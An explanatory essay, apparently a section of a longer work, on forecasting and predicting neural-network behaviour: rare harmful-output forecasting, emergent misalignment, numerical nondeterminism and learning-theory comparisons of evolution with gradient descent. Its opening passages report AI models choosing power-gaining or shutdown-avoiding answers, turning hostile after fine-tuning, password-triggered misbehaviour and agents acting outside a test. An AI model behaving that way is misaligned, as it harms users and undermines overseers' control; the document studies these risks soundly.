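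For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, it will be about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%, although no query in the test of 1,000 came close to that.

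To check the method, the team had a language model write queries designed to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each substance. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast what would happen with up to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. In most experiments they measured the probability of one harmful text or keyword, which takes much less computation than generating many replies and judging each one.

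They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the test queries instead of concentrating on the highest. The table gives the average error of each method as the factor by which a typical forecast missed.

| Quantity forecast | Method of Jones and colleagues | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the deployment queries | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries with an elicitation probability above a threshold | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
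| Chance of at least one harmful output, forecast from 1,000 queries | 20 | 300 |

An average error of a factor of 50 is better than it sounds, because most of the probabilities were tiny and 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If the average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. It is better to forecast too high than too low, since a forecast that is too low makes a model seem safer than it is.

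In a more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled many complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a keyword specific to the substance. In 75% of cases, the method correctly forecast whether the worst query would have an elicitation probability above one half.

They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts, the instructions developers use to set a model up for a job, and asked it multiple-choice questions. One answer to each question was misaligned, such as choosing to gain power or avoid being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were wrong by about 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a forecast is most useful. The team warns that answers to multiple-choice questions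 may not reflect how a model behaves in open-ended situations.

The experiments also showed that a deployment can be risky even if each query carries very little risk. If each of a million queries independently has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the tests, and all the queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt their queries to the model. Their method also depends on danger increasing gradually from the typical query to the worst. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret password, the other prompts may give no warning. So the method is useful for forecasting failures that are merely rare, but much less useful for the sort of function Arvan describes.

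### Surprises and their causes

Undecidability is a poor explanation for any surprise that has already happened. A chatbot's strange reply ended after a finite number of steps, so someone with an exact copy of the system and its input could have produced it in advance. To explain why nobody expected it, we have to look at what people knew and tried.

Betley and colleagues reported one such surprise in 2025. They fine-tuned a language model, training it further on the narrow task of writing code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then sometimes gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for the flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Other researchers later produced emergent misalignment by training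 models on bad medical advice.

Before publication, the team asked researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers rated the actual ones highly surprising. But anyone could have discovered the effect by repeating the training and asking the same questions, and the model took only moments to produce each answer. The researchers lacked a theory of how training on one task changes behaviour on others. The effect may have occurred because a general tendency to harm the user is simpler to learn than one limited to code. If so, the networks' preference for simple functions would help to explain the surprise. Universality would not, because fine-tuning need not change it.

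Emergent misalignment also limits what a record of past behaviour can show. A record covers only the weights that produced it, and fine-tuning changes those weights. A thousand tests in which the original model behaved well may be a poor guide to the fine-tuned model, even if the extra training seems harmless.

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on agents that had acted outside a test. Undecidability doesn't explain this behaviour either, because the agents acted within a limited time on finite machines.

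A model sometimes gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token. This seems to contradict the claim that a network with fixed weights computes a fixed function. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines traced the differences to numerical effects.

Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4 and rounds this to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

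Real hardware keeps more digits, but a network performs billions of additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model adds to its text, and everything after it may then differ. The order of the additions can depend on how many users' requests a server processes together. That number varies from moment to moment, and users can't see it.

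The output depends on the server's workload as well as on the prompt and the weights. The system looks random only to someone who doesn't account for the workload. Thinking Machines made the outputs repeatable by having the server add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests it was processing. This removed the unpredictability without changing the model's weights or what it could compute.

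## Whether learning theory separates evolution from learning

Training and evolution can both produce a universal system that nobody programmed. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper is one such system, with a brain produced by mutation and selection. In principle, evolution and training can reach the same computations. If they couldn't, we might learn little about trained systems from evolved ones. Some theorems separate evolution from learning by how much time and data each needs, but gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks, can fall on either side of that separation.

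### No difference in principle

Neary and Woods's universal machine has 15 states and two symbols, so its table has 30 entries. Each entry specifies one of two symbols, one of two directions, and either one of 15 next states or a halt, which gives 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 possible values. Six bits can encode an entry, so a 180-bit genome can encode the whole table. At most 180 single-bit mutations separate any two genomes of this length. If mutations keep occurring at random, a lineage will eventually reach the universal table, even without selection.

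A program that tries every table in turn will also find it. A procedure that keeps trying new weights for a network will too, since some weight settings make the network universal when it has unlimited external memory.

These searches are far too slow to matter. Trying all 64^30 (about 1.5 × 10^54) possible tables at a billion per second would take nearly 5 × 10^37 years. *Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) likewise points out that random search in biology would need exponential time, which is much too long to explain the complexity of living things. A useful comparison between evolution and learning therefore has to be about efficiency.

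### Valiant's model of evolution

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning in 1984. A PAC learner sees random examples with their correct labels. It must find, in polynomial time and with high probability, a function that labels nearly all new examples correctly. Time is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*. For *n* = 100, *n*² is 10,000, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

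Valiant's model of evolution is a restricted form of PAC learning. An organism meets conditions described by *n* variables, each +1 or −1, such as whether a cell is making a certain protein. An ideal function *f* gives the best response to each combination, also +1 or −1. The organism's genome is a representation *r*, a description of the function that the organism actually computes. If *D*(*x*) is the probability of meeting the conditions *x*, the organism's performance is its average agreement with the ideal function:

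$$\mathrm{Perf}_f(r) = \sum_x f(x)\,r(x)\,D(x) = 1 - 2\Pr[r(x) \neq f(x)].$$

A perfect organism scores 1, one that is always wrong scores −1, and one that guesses scores about 0. Each generation goes as follows:

1. Mutation produces a set of variants of the current genome. The set has polynomial size and includes the current genome itself.
2. Each variant meets a polynomial number of random conditions, and its average agreement with *f* on these is its measured performance.
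3. A variant is beneficial if it beats the current genome by at least some tolerance *t*, and neutral if it is neither that much better nor more than *t* worse.
4. If there are beneficial variants, one of them becomes the next genome. Otherwise a neutral variant does. Variants that mutation produces more often are more likely to be chosen.

A class of functions is evolvable over *D* if a single scheme of this kind almost always brings performance as close to 1 as we like within polynomially many generations, for every ideal function in the class and every starting genome.

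The model allows any efficient program to generate the mutations, whether it copies, deletes or rearranges parts of the genome or does something no cell could do. But selection can use only a variant's overall performance, so nothing in the process can react to the particular conditions in which the variant failed.

Valiant proves that monotone conjunctions are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally likely. A monotone conjunction is a rule such as "respond if variables 1, 2 and 3 are all +1". Mutations add a variable to the rule, remove one or swap one for another, which gives about *n*² variants. Suppose the rule just quoted is the ideal function and the organism starts by always responding. Its performance might then rise as follows:

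| Variables in the organism's rule | Performance |
|---|---|
| None (always respond) | −3/4 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 1, 4 | 1/2 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 3/4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7/8 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 |

Variable 4 has nothing to do with the ideal function, but adding it helps at first, because an organism that always responds does so far too often. Once the other three variables are in place, removing variable 4 improves performance. Each step takes only one mutation and brings enough benefit for selection to favour it.

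Polynomial resources can still be enormous. Valiant proves that a number of experiences proportional to (*n*/ε)^6 is enough to reach performance 1 − ε, where *n* is the number of variables. For 100 variables and ε = 0.1, this is 10^18, ignoring constant factors. Valiant expects natural processes to have more modest bounds, and a sharper analysis might lower this one.

### Feldman's theorem

Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that evolvability in this model is the same as learnability from correlational statistical queries. A learner of this kind never sees a labelled example. It may only choose a function φ with values between −1 and 1 and ask for its average agreement with the target,

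$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\varphi(x) f(x)],$$

and the answer may be wrong by up to some tolerance τ. Kanade (2011), in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*, states the conditions for efficiency: the learner must run in polynomial time, and 1/τ must be at most polynomial. Without the second condition, one answer with enough digits could reveal an exponential amount of detail.

A correlational learner can do whatever evolution does, because performance is an average agreement. The learner can query the performance of every variant and carry out the selection itself.

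The converse also holds, because a genome can store the answers to a learner's queries. This is more surprising, since a learner plans its queries, while evolution only keeps whatever performs well. Suppose the learner's query is whether φ agrees with the target more than chance would allow. Mutation can produce two variants, one that adds a little of φ to the organism's behaviour and stores the answer "yes", and another that leaves the behaviour alone and stores "no". If φ agrees well enough with the target, only the first variant is beneficial, so it becomes the next genome. If it doesn't, the "no" variant usually takes over, provided mutation produces it much more often. The next mutation can then depend on the stored answer. When the genome holds enough answers, a further mutation turns it into the function that the learner would have chosen. The full proof also handles complications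 such as arbitrary starting genomes.

I doubt that mutations in biological evolution often carry out a learning algorithm step by step. The theorem shows what is possible under Valiant's rules, and its main use is to derive limits on evolution from limits on correlational learners.

### Why evolution cannot find a parity

A parity function outputs 1 if the number of ones in a chosen subset of the input bits is odd, and 0 otherwise. With *n* input bits, the learner doesn't know which of the 2^*n* possible subsets was chosen. Michael Kearns proved in 1998 that no algorithm can learn parities efficiently from statistical queries, and Valiant concluded that parities are not evolvable.

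Write −1 for a one and +1 for a zero. The parity of a subset *S* is then a product,

$$\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i,$$

which is −1 when the number of ones in *S* is odd. Multiply the parities of two different subsets. Any variable in both subsets appears twice and cancels, since (−1)² = 1, but at least one variable is left over. Flipping that variable flips the product, so over all inputs the product is +1 exactly as often as it is −1. Two different parities therefore agree on exactly half of all inputs. Even a guess that is wrong about only one member of the subset performs no better than tossing a coin.

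Now take any query φ and let *c_S* be its average agreement with χ_*S*. Because the parities are uncorrelated,

$$0 \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\varphi - \textstyle\sum_S c_S\chi_S\big)^2\Big] = \mathbb{E}[\varphi^2] - \sum_S c_S^2.$$

Since φ lies between −1 and 1, the squares of all the *c_S* add up to at most 1. If *k* parities each have an agreement with φ of at least *t* or at most −*t*, then *kt*² ≤ 1, so *k* is at most 1/*t*².

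With 100 bits and *t* = 0.001, a query can detect at most a million of the roughly 1.27 × 10^30 parities. Zero is an acceptable answer for all the others, so it rules out only the parities the query can detect. A learner that keeps getting zeros may therefore need about 10^24 queries.

Variants of a genome face the same limit. Suppose a population tries a billion variants in each of a billion generations, and selection can detect differences of about 0.001. For a randomly chosen parity, the chance that selection can tell any of these variants apart from the rest is less than one in a million. The proof doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard.

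Someone who sees individual examples can find the parity with school algebra. Write the bits as 0 and 1 again, and let *a_i* be 1 if bit *i* belongs to the subset and 0 if not. Each example then gives a linear equation in which only odd and even matter. With three bits, suppose that 110 has the label 1, 011 has the label 1, and 100 has the label 0. The equations are

$$a_1 + a_2 = 1, \qquad a_2 + a_3 = 1, \qquad a_1 = 0,$$

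so *a*₂ = 1 and *a*₃ = 0, and the subset contains only the second bit. With 100 bits, about 102 random examples are enough on average, and eliminating the variables one by one takes roughly a million elementary steps.

Parities are thus efficiently learnable but not evolvable. Valiant acknowledges that they may seem biologically unnatural, but replies that his theory predicts this. Their apparent unnaturalness only weakly supports the theory, since organisms might lack parity circuits simply because they never needed any.

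The advantage of elimination is also easily lost, because one wrong label can ruin the solution. Kearns, by contrast, showed how to make any learner based on statistical queries withstand random label errors. Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, reports that researchers have derived virtually all known noise-tolerant learning algorithms from such learners. The ability to use individual labels is therefore most useful when those labels are reliable.

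Evolution can also fail when it has plenty of information. Kanade constructs a class of functions whose values on certain inputs encode a list of labelled examples of a hidden circuit. The mutation program can recover the list from performance scores, but it must then find a circuit that fits the examples. No efficient program can do this for every such class unless small circuits are efficiently learnable in general, which would contradict standard cryptographic assumptions. Learners that see individual examples face the same difficulty, so it doesn't separate evolution from learning.

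### Gradient descent as a series of correlational queries

Gradient descent changes each weight of a network a little in the direction that reduces a loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the labels. A common choice is the squared loss, ½(*f_w*(*x*) − *y*)², where *f_w*(*x*) is the output of the network with weights *w*, and *y* is the label. Its derivative with respect to one weight *w_i*, averaged over the data, is

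$$\mathbb{E}\left[f_w(x)\,\frac{\partial f_w(x)}{\partial w_i}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[y\,\frac{\partial f_w(x)}{\partial w_i}\right].$$

The label appears only in the second term, which is the average agreement between the label and the sensitivity of the output to *w_i*, a function of the input. Each weight's update thus contains the answer to one correlational query, apart from a scale factor if the sensitivity exceeds 1.

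Gradient descent faces the same barrier as evolution if the averages cover all inputs and noise hides their last digits. For example, training a network with a million weights for a million steps involves 10^12 queries. If the sensitivities lie between −1 and 1 and noise hides any agreement below 0.001, the chance that even one query gives a visible signal for a random parity of 100 bits is about one in a trillion.

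*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves a precise version of this for polynomial-size networks with any architecture and any starting weights. For large enough *n*, gradient descent with full averages needs at least 2^(*n*/10) steps to learn a random parity function on *n* bits noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes noise in the gradients, but only an exponentially small amount. Gaussian elimination would still work with that little noise in the labels, so the failure comes from averaging rather than bad data.

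The theorem requires some noise because, with exact arithmetic, a designer could start parts of the network at an unstable point, where even an exponentially small signal would grow over time.

Parities of small subsets are much easier to learn. There are only 161,700 ways to choose three bits out of 100, so a learner can test them all. Abbe and Sandon show that full-average descent can efficiently learn a random parity of *k* bits if and only if *k* stays fixed as the total number of bits, *n*, grows.

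The theorem applies when the subset of bits is unknown and could be any of the 2^*n* possible subsets. It is consistent with the experiments of Delétang and colleagues, in which recurrent networks learned to tell perfectly whether a string contained an odd number of ones. That task is a single parity, over all the bits, and an architecture can happen to suit one particular function.

### Learning from one example at a time

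People usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from one example or a small batch, and the barrier can then disappear. For a single example, the label term is *y* times a number that the network can compute from the input. A change in the weight can therefore reveal *y*, whereas an average over all inputs mixes the labels together.

Abbe and Sandon prove that this difference can be decisive. For any learning problem that some polynomial-time algorithm can solve from samples, there is a network of polynomial size that stochastic gradient descent trains to almost the same accuracy. For parities, their network works roughly like this:

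1. One part of the network is a fixed circuit. Its units are flat for the inputs they receive, meaning that small changes in those inputs don't affect their output. Their derivatives are therefore zero, and training never alters the circuit.
2. Another part is a memory in which the sign of a weight represents one bit. The circuit can open or close the path from that weight to the output. If the path is open and the network's answer is wrong, the update reverses the sign. If the path is closed, the weight stays as it is.
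3. When a new example arrives, the circuit checks whether the stored examples already determine its label. If so, it calculates the label by linear algebra and outputs it.
4. If not, the circuit guesses a label at random, prepares to store the example with this label, and outputs the opposite label. If the guess was right, the output is wrong, so the update stores the example. If the guess was wrong, the output is right and nothing changes.

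About half of the guesses are right, so the network needs about 2*n* examples. For 100 bits, it needs about 200 examples and 10,100 bits of memory, plus a small counter.

The network contributes nearly everything here, because its designers built the elimination method into the starting weights. Gradient descent only flips bits of memory when the output is wrong, and a simple rule that did the same could replace it without changing the result. Random networks likewise get much of their universality from the outer loop and the codebook.

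The designers don't need to know in advance that the task involves parities. Abbe and Sandon point out that the fixed circuit could instead run a general method that learns anything learnable within a given polynomial limit on time and samples. But the designers would then have built that method into the network.

Abbe and Sandon call their choices "in many ways unreasonable". Nobody uses their activation function in practice, the learning rate is deliberately set so high that updates overshoot, and running the original algorithm directly would be far more efficient. They outline how a more ordinary network might do the same. But the theorem applies to networks with carefully chosen starting weights, whereas ordinary training starts from random ones. It refutes the claim that stochastic gradient descent can never learn parities, but it gives no reason to expect that a typical network will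 learn them.

Using single examples turns out not to be essential either. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, show that what matters is the batch size *b* compared with the precision ρ of the gradients. One example contributes a fraction 1/*b* of a batch's average. If the rounding is finer than that, the last digits of the average still contain information about individual labels, and a suitable network can extract it. For the squared loss, Abbe and colleagues prove that:

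- if *b*ρ is below 1/8, descent on a suitable model can imitate any method that learns from samples;
- if *b* is much larger than log(*n*)/ρ², descent can do no more than a learner with statistical queries.

For a batch of 1,000 examples, the first condition requires steps finer than 1/8,000 on a scale from −1 to 1. A step of 2^−13 is enough, and 2^−23 is enough for a batch of a million. Each tenfold increase in batch size requires only three or four more binary digits. The same holds for descent that uses one fixed training set at every step, with the size of the set in place of *b*.

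Learning theory therefore separates learners that can recover individual labels from learners that can access only approximate averages. Evolution in Valiant's model is always in the second group. Gradient descent may be in either, depending on numerical details unrelated to whether the architecture is Turing-complete.

### Graded responses and recombination

Valiant's organisms give yes-or-no responses, but a cell can also make a little more or a little less of a protein. Suppose that *r*(*x*) may be any number between −1 and 1, and that the cost of an error grows with its square. The average cost is then

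$$\mathbb{E}[(r - f)^2] = \mathbb{E}[r^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[r f] + 1.$$

For yes-or-no responses, *r*² is always 1, so the loss depends only on the correlation between *r* and *f*. For graded responses, *r*² varies, and its average depends on which conditions are common. Selection therefore provides information about both the environment and the ideal function.

This extra information is just what separates correlational queries from general statistical queries, in which a learner may ask for the average of any function ψ(*x*, *y*) of an input and its label. When labels are ±1, we can split any such function into two parts:

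$$\psi(x,y) = \frac{\psi(x,1) + \psi(x,-1)}{2} + y\,\frac{\psi(x,1) - \psi(x,-1)}{2}.$$

The second part is a correlational query, and the first depends only on the inputs. If the learner already knows how common each input is, it can work out the first part without a query, so general queries give it no advantage over correlational ones.

Feldman proved that evolution with graded responses and squared cost is as powerful as learning from statistical queries. Graded responses make simple functions such as conjunctions evolvable under every distribution of conditions, which they aren't when responses are yes or no. Feldman's method for conjunctions slightly adjusts the contribution of each variable, and performance never falls below its starting level. In this respect, evolution resembles gradient descent with the squared loss, whose first term also carries information about the inputs.

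Linear separators are a more natural example than parities of functions that some learners can find but evolution with yes-or-no responses cannot always find. A linear separator responds when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, as a single unit in a neural network might. Linear programming can learn one from examples under any distribution. Feldman showed that no evolutionary algorithm with yes-or-no responses can do even slightly better than guessing under every distribution. However, *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (Kanade, Valiant and Vaughan, 2010) describes an evolutionary algorithm that finds separators when the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, so whether evolution can find a function can depend on how inputs are distributed in the environment.

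Recombination, which mixes the genomes of different individuals, doesn't enlarge the class of evolvable functions in this model. A correlational learner can simulate a population by querying the performance of each member and splicing the genomes itself, so by Feldman's theorem, mutation alone can reach the same functions with polynomial resources. Evolution with recombination may still take many fewer generations, since useful changes from two individuals can combine in one descendant. Valiant suggests including recombination in the model by treating a population's genomes as one long genome and splicing as another kind of mutation.

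Neither change helps with parities. Every offspring still computes some function, and any function agrees detectably with at most 1/*t*² of the parities.

| Process | What it can use | Can it efficiently learn an unknown parity? |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution with yes-or-no responses | Correlational queries | No |
| Evolution with graded responses and squared cost | General statistical queries | No |
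| Gradient descent with large batches and coarse precision | General statistical queries | No |
| Gradient descent with single examples or fine precision | Individual labels | Yes, with a specially built network |
| Elimination | Individual labels | Yes, if the labels are reliable |

### Targets that change

The parity theorem is about one fixed target, with no reward for anything else. Valiant thinks that biological evolution proceeds in stages, each with its own target, and that the results of one stage become building blocks for the next. He calls this "evolvable target pursuit" and argues that it can build circuits of any complexity, as long as each layer is useful in itself.

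Even parities would be easy to learn if the environment rewarded them in stages. Suppose the subset contains 50 of 100 bits, and the environment first rewards the parity of just two of them. The organism has 4,950 pairs to try. Once it finds the right pair, it can use that pair's parity as a new variable, and the environment can reward the parity of that variable and one more bit. Each later stage has at most 98 candidates, so all 49 stages together require fewer than 10,000 trials.

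The difficulty is that the environment must reward the right partial parities in the right order. Valiant describes the match between the environment and earlier results as serendipitous. A person training a neural network can arrange this sequence on purpose, and gradient descent can learn parities of two bits. A good sequence of targets can therefore remove the barrier for both evolution and gradient descent.

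Kanade and colleagues prove that, for any fixed distribution of conditions, every evolvable class has an evolutionary algorithm that can follow a slowly drifting target. After a polynomial number of generations, the organism performs well at almost every moment for as long as the drift continues. The target may have to drift very slowly, but the maximum permitted speed shrinks only polynomially as *n* grows.

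### Predicting what either process produces

If a class of functions is evolvable, we can predict the result of evolution in a limited sense. Given the ideal function and the distribution of conditions, we know that the organism's behaviour will eventually match that function in almost all conditions. PAC learning gives the same kind of guarantee for a learned function.

Like the error limit for trained networks, this guarantee covers only average performance, so it allows rare exceptions. Suppose that the ideal response is +1 only when 20 specific variables are all +1, and −1 otherwise. If all combinations are equally likely, the ideal response is +1 about once in a million cases. An organism that always responds −1 has a performance above 0.999998, and counts as a success under Valiant's definition for most practical values of ε. Someone who relied on the theorem to predict that the organism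 would respond ideally would be wrong whenever all 20 variables were +1.

Valiant conjectures that if only limited classes of functions are evolvable, complex organisms must consist of many small modules with separate roles. Such systems might be easier to understand and therefore to predict. The same reasoning would apply to any learner that depends on correlational queries. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks evolved by mutation differ in practice from networks trained by gradient descent.

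Valiant's model also excludes computation without a time limit, which the argument from Turing-completeness depends on. Valiant requires that an organism's response to any condition be computable in polynomial time. No genome in the model can therefore run another program indefinitely, so the halting problem never arises. The separations between evolution and learning apply to functions whose computation always finishes, and they would be the same if no universal machine existed.

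## How networks evolved by mutation compare with networks trained by gradient descent

Learning theory distinguishes evolution from gradient descent by which functions each can reach efficiently. Even when both reach the same function, they may produce very different networks. Evolution by small mutations is mathematically a noisy form of gradient descent, but when researchers compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one evolved and one trained by gradient descent, the two reacted very differently to a change in a single weight.

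### Small mutations follow the gradient

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied about the simplest kind of evolution there is, a single network that mutates again and again:

1. Add a small random number to every weight. The numbers come from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Calculate how much the mutation changes the loss *U*.
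3. If the loss doesn't rise, keep the mutation. If it rises by Δ*U*, keep the mutation with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta U}$, and otherwise undo it.

The number β sets how strict selection is. If β is infinite, no harmful mutation survives.

To see why this follows the gradient, call the mutation ε and pair it with its exact opposite, −ε, which is equally likely. Suppose that ε lowers the loss by a tiny amount *a*. Then −ε raises it by about *a*. The network always keeps ε, but it keeps −ε only with probability $e^{-\beta a}$, or about 1 − β*a*. On average, the pair moves the weights by

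$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\varepsilon - (1-\beta a)\,\varepsilon\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\beta a\,\varepsilon.$$

The opposites nearly cancel, and what remains is a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For small mutations, *a* is −ε·∇*U*, where ∇*U* is the gradient, so averaging over all mutations gives

$$\text{average change in the weights} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla U.$$

This is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate (the factor that sets the size of each step) of βσ²/2. If β is infinite, the average step is about 0.4σ long and points straight downhill, however steep the slope.

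The result describes average behaviour, and a single lineage also drifts at random. In a network with a million weights, a typical mutation moves the weights a distance of about 1,000σ. With infinite β, a mutation that survives moves them only about 0.8σ downhill on average, and the rest of the movement is sideways. Mutations must therefore be very small for the sideways movement to do no harm.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the result by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. For a network with 90 weights and infinite β, the average of 1,000 evolving copies stayed close to gradient descent, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. For a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, the average of 100 copies was essentially the network that gradient descent produced. With β set to 1,000, individual copies looked little like the network trained by gradient descent, although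 their average still followed it.

Evolution stops matching gradient descent as mutations get larger. In the deep network, the match was gone by the time mutations were a thousand times larger than in the successful test. Networks evolved with larger mutations can still learn, but they follow a different path from gradient descent. With very large mutations, they don't learn in any reasonable time.

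The theorem also leaves out much of what people usually mean by evolution, because it covers a single network with a fixed architecture, without recombination or competitors. Selection depends only on the total loss, so the process resembles gradient descent with full averages, which the theorems on evolvability group with evolution.

### Deriving gradient descent from population genetics

Two later papers start from biological models instead. In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023) use a model in which selection is strong and mutations are so rare that each one spreads through the population or disappears before the next arrives. The corresponding algorithm tries random changes to the weights one at a time and keeps the best. They prove that if the steps are tiny and the loss is smooth, the best change approaches a step of stochastic gradient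 descent as the number of trials goes to infinity.

The proof by Kucharavy and colleagues assumes infinitely many trials, and random mutation needs many trials to find a direction close to the gradient. In a network with only 100 weights, about one random direction in 20 million lies within 60 degrees of it. Kucharavy and colleagues don't think that practical algorithms need infinitely many trials, because they treat the error from a limited number as noise, which can help gradient descent find solutions that generalise. Their proof doesn't cover algorithms that combine several mutations into one update.

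In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) objects that the 2020 paper's rule for keeping mutations comes from physics, where β is inversely proportional to temperature, and has no counterpart in biology. He accepts the mathematics but thinks biologists can learn nothing from it. He prefers the population-genetics approach of Kucharavy and colleagues, but points out that it yields only the most basic form of gradient descent.

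His own derivation begins with the Price equation, which relates the change in a population's average trait to variation and selection. For example, a population might have three equally large groups of organisms with trait values of 9, 10 and 11, whose members leave one, two and three offspring each. If the offspring inherit the trait, its average rises from 10 to 10⅓. If the values were instead 8, 10 and 12, and each extra unit of the trait still brought one more offspring, the members would leave none, two and four. The average would then rise to 11⅓, four times as far, because doubling the spread quadruples the variance. In both cases the population moves toward higher fitness by an amount proportional to its variance, without anyone calculating a gradient, so variance plays the same role as the learning rate in gradient descent.

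Grimmer then divides an asexual population into lineages and asks how randomly each lineage's average must move if the lineages together are to reproduce the evolution of the whole. To a first approximation, the random movement in generation *g* must have variance

$$W_g = \mu^2 I - (V_{g+1} - V_g),$$

where μ² is the variance that mutation adds to each weight, *I* is the identity matrix and *V_g* is the variance within the lineage. Whatever variation mutation adds must either widen the lineage or shift its average. With this noise added, stochastic gradient descent becomes a faithful simulation of asexual evolution, and so do several more elaborate methods. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, needs a change to its momentum term, which carries part of each update over to the next.

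Grimmer presents this as a reinterpretation of known algorithms. Ordinary training lacks the required noise, so the derivation doesn't show that it already simulates evolution. But the derivation does weaken the common view that evolution makes no use of gradients, because selection in a varied population follows them automatically.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The strongest evidence that evolved and trained networks differ comes from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which used networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Each image came from a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the site produced the next 15 by mutating and sometimes crossing their networks. The site's algorithm, NEAT, started with very small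 networks and occasionally added neurons and connections. Users could publish an image for others to continue from, and one line of descent led to an image of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as a standard layered network that does the same computation. They then trained a second network of the same design, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, using all the pixels of a 256 × 256 image for 100,000 steps. The two networks' images look identical. They needed the layered version because gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts to train the original, sparser wiring.

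Each neuron in these networks has one value per pixel, so researchers can view everything it does as a picture, which isn't usually possible. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Its neurons produce only 24 different pictures. The trained network's neurons produce many more, most of them irregular patchworks, and none of its 12 layers before the output is symmetric.

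Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time and redrew the image. In the evolved skull network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink, whereas every weight in the trained network distorts the skull in a meaningless way. They did the same with networks that draw an apple and a butterfly. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem from side to side. In the trained apple network, changing the apple's size also changes its stem.

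The evolved network can do this because it represents symmetry once. Some of its neurons apply a bell curve to their input, which gives the same value at 0.3 and −0.3. If later neurons receive the horizontal position only through such a neuron, they can't treat left and right differently, and a change to their weights affects both sides. The trained network draws the two sides separately, and the results happen to match. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals "fractured" and "entangled", and the evolved network's "unified" and "factored".

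The contrast remained when the researchers changed many weights together in random directions. They ran this test because the trained network might be just as orderly but spread each feature over several neurons, which would make single weights the wrong thing to vary. The contrast also remained when they trained networks made only of ReLU units. They chose which weight changes to print, aiming to show both networks at their best, but published all of them.

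We can check both networks' outputs on every pixel, whereas we can never check a language model on every possible input. The outputs match, but we can't use them to predict what either network will do after someone alters its weights. This unpredictability doesn't come from Turing-completeness, since both networks pass each pixel through a fixed number of layers and then stop.

### Was it the method or the goal?

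The two searches differed in their goals as well as their methods, so comparing them doesn't show that evolution itself produces orderly networks and gradient descent messy ones. Gradient descent was aimed at the finished skull from the first step, while Picbreeder users had no fixed target and followed whatever looked interesting. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between the 20th and 36th generations, long before any image resembled a skull, and later images inherited it.

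Kumar and colleagues report that Woolley and Stanley (2011) ran NEAT, the algorithm used in Picbreeder, with finished Picbreeder images as explicit targets and no people choosing images. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the original networks for the same images. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that the absence of a target matters more than the algorithm, and they expect evolutionary algorithms with a single fixed objective to produce fractured networks too.

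The theorem of Whitelam and colleagues supports the same conclusion. If we fixed the architecture and evolved the weights towards the finished skull by very small mutations, we should on average get the network that gradient descent finds, with the same patchwork internals. So the orderly internals must come from something the theorem doesn't cover, such as changing goals, growing networks or larger mutations.

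Human taste may also be part of the explanation, because people like symmetric images and tend to choose them. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the human users with AI models that can interpret images. A network that produced a skull in this version had much less fractured internals than those from gradient descent, but they didn't divide neatly into features such as a mouth that opens. One skull is weak evidence, but it suggests that open-ended selection helps even without human taste, and that human taste helps further.

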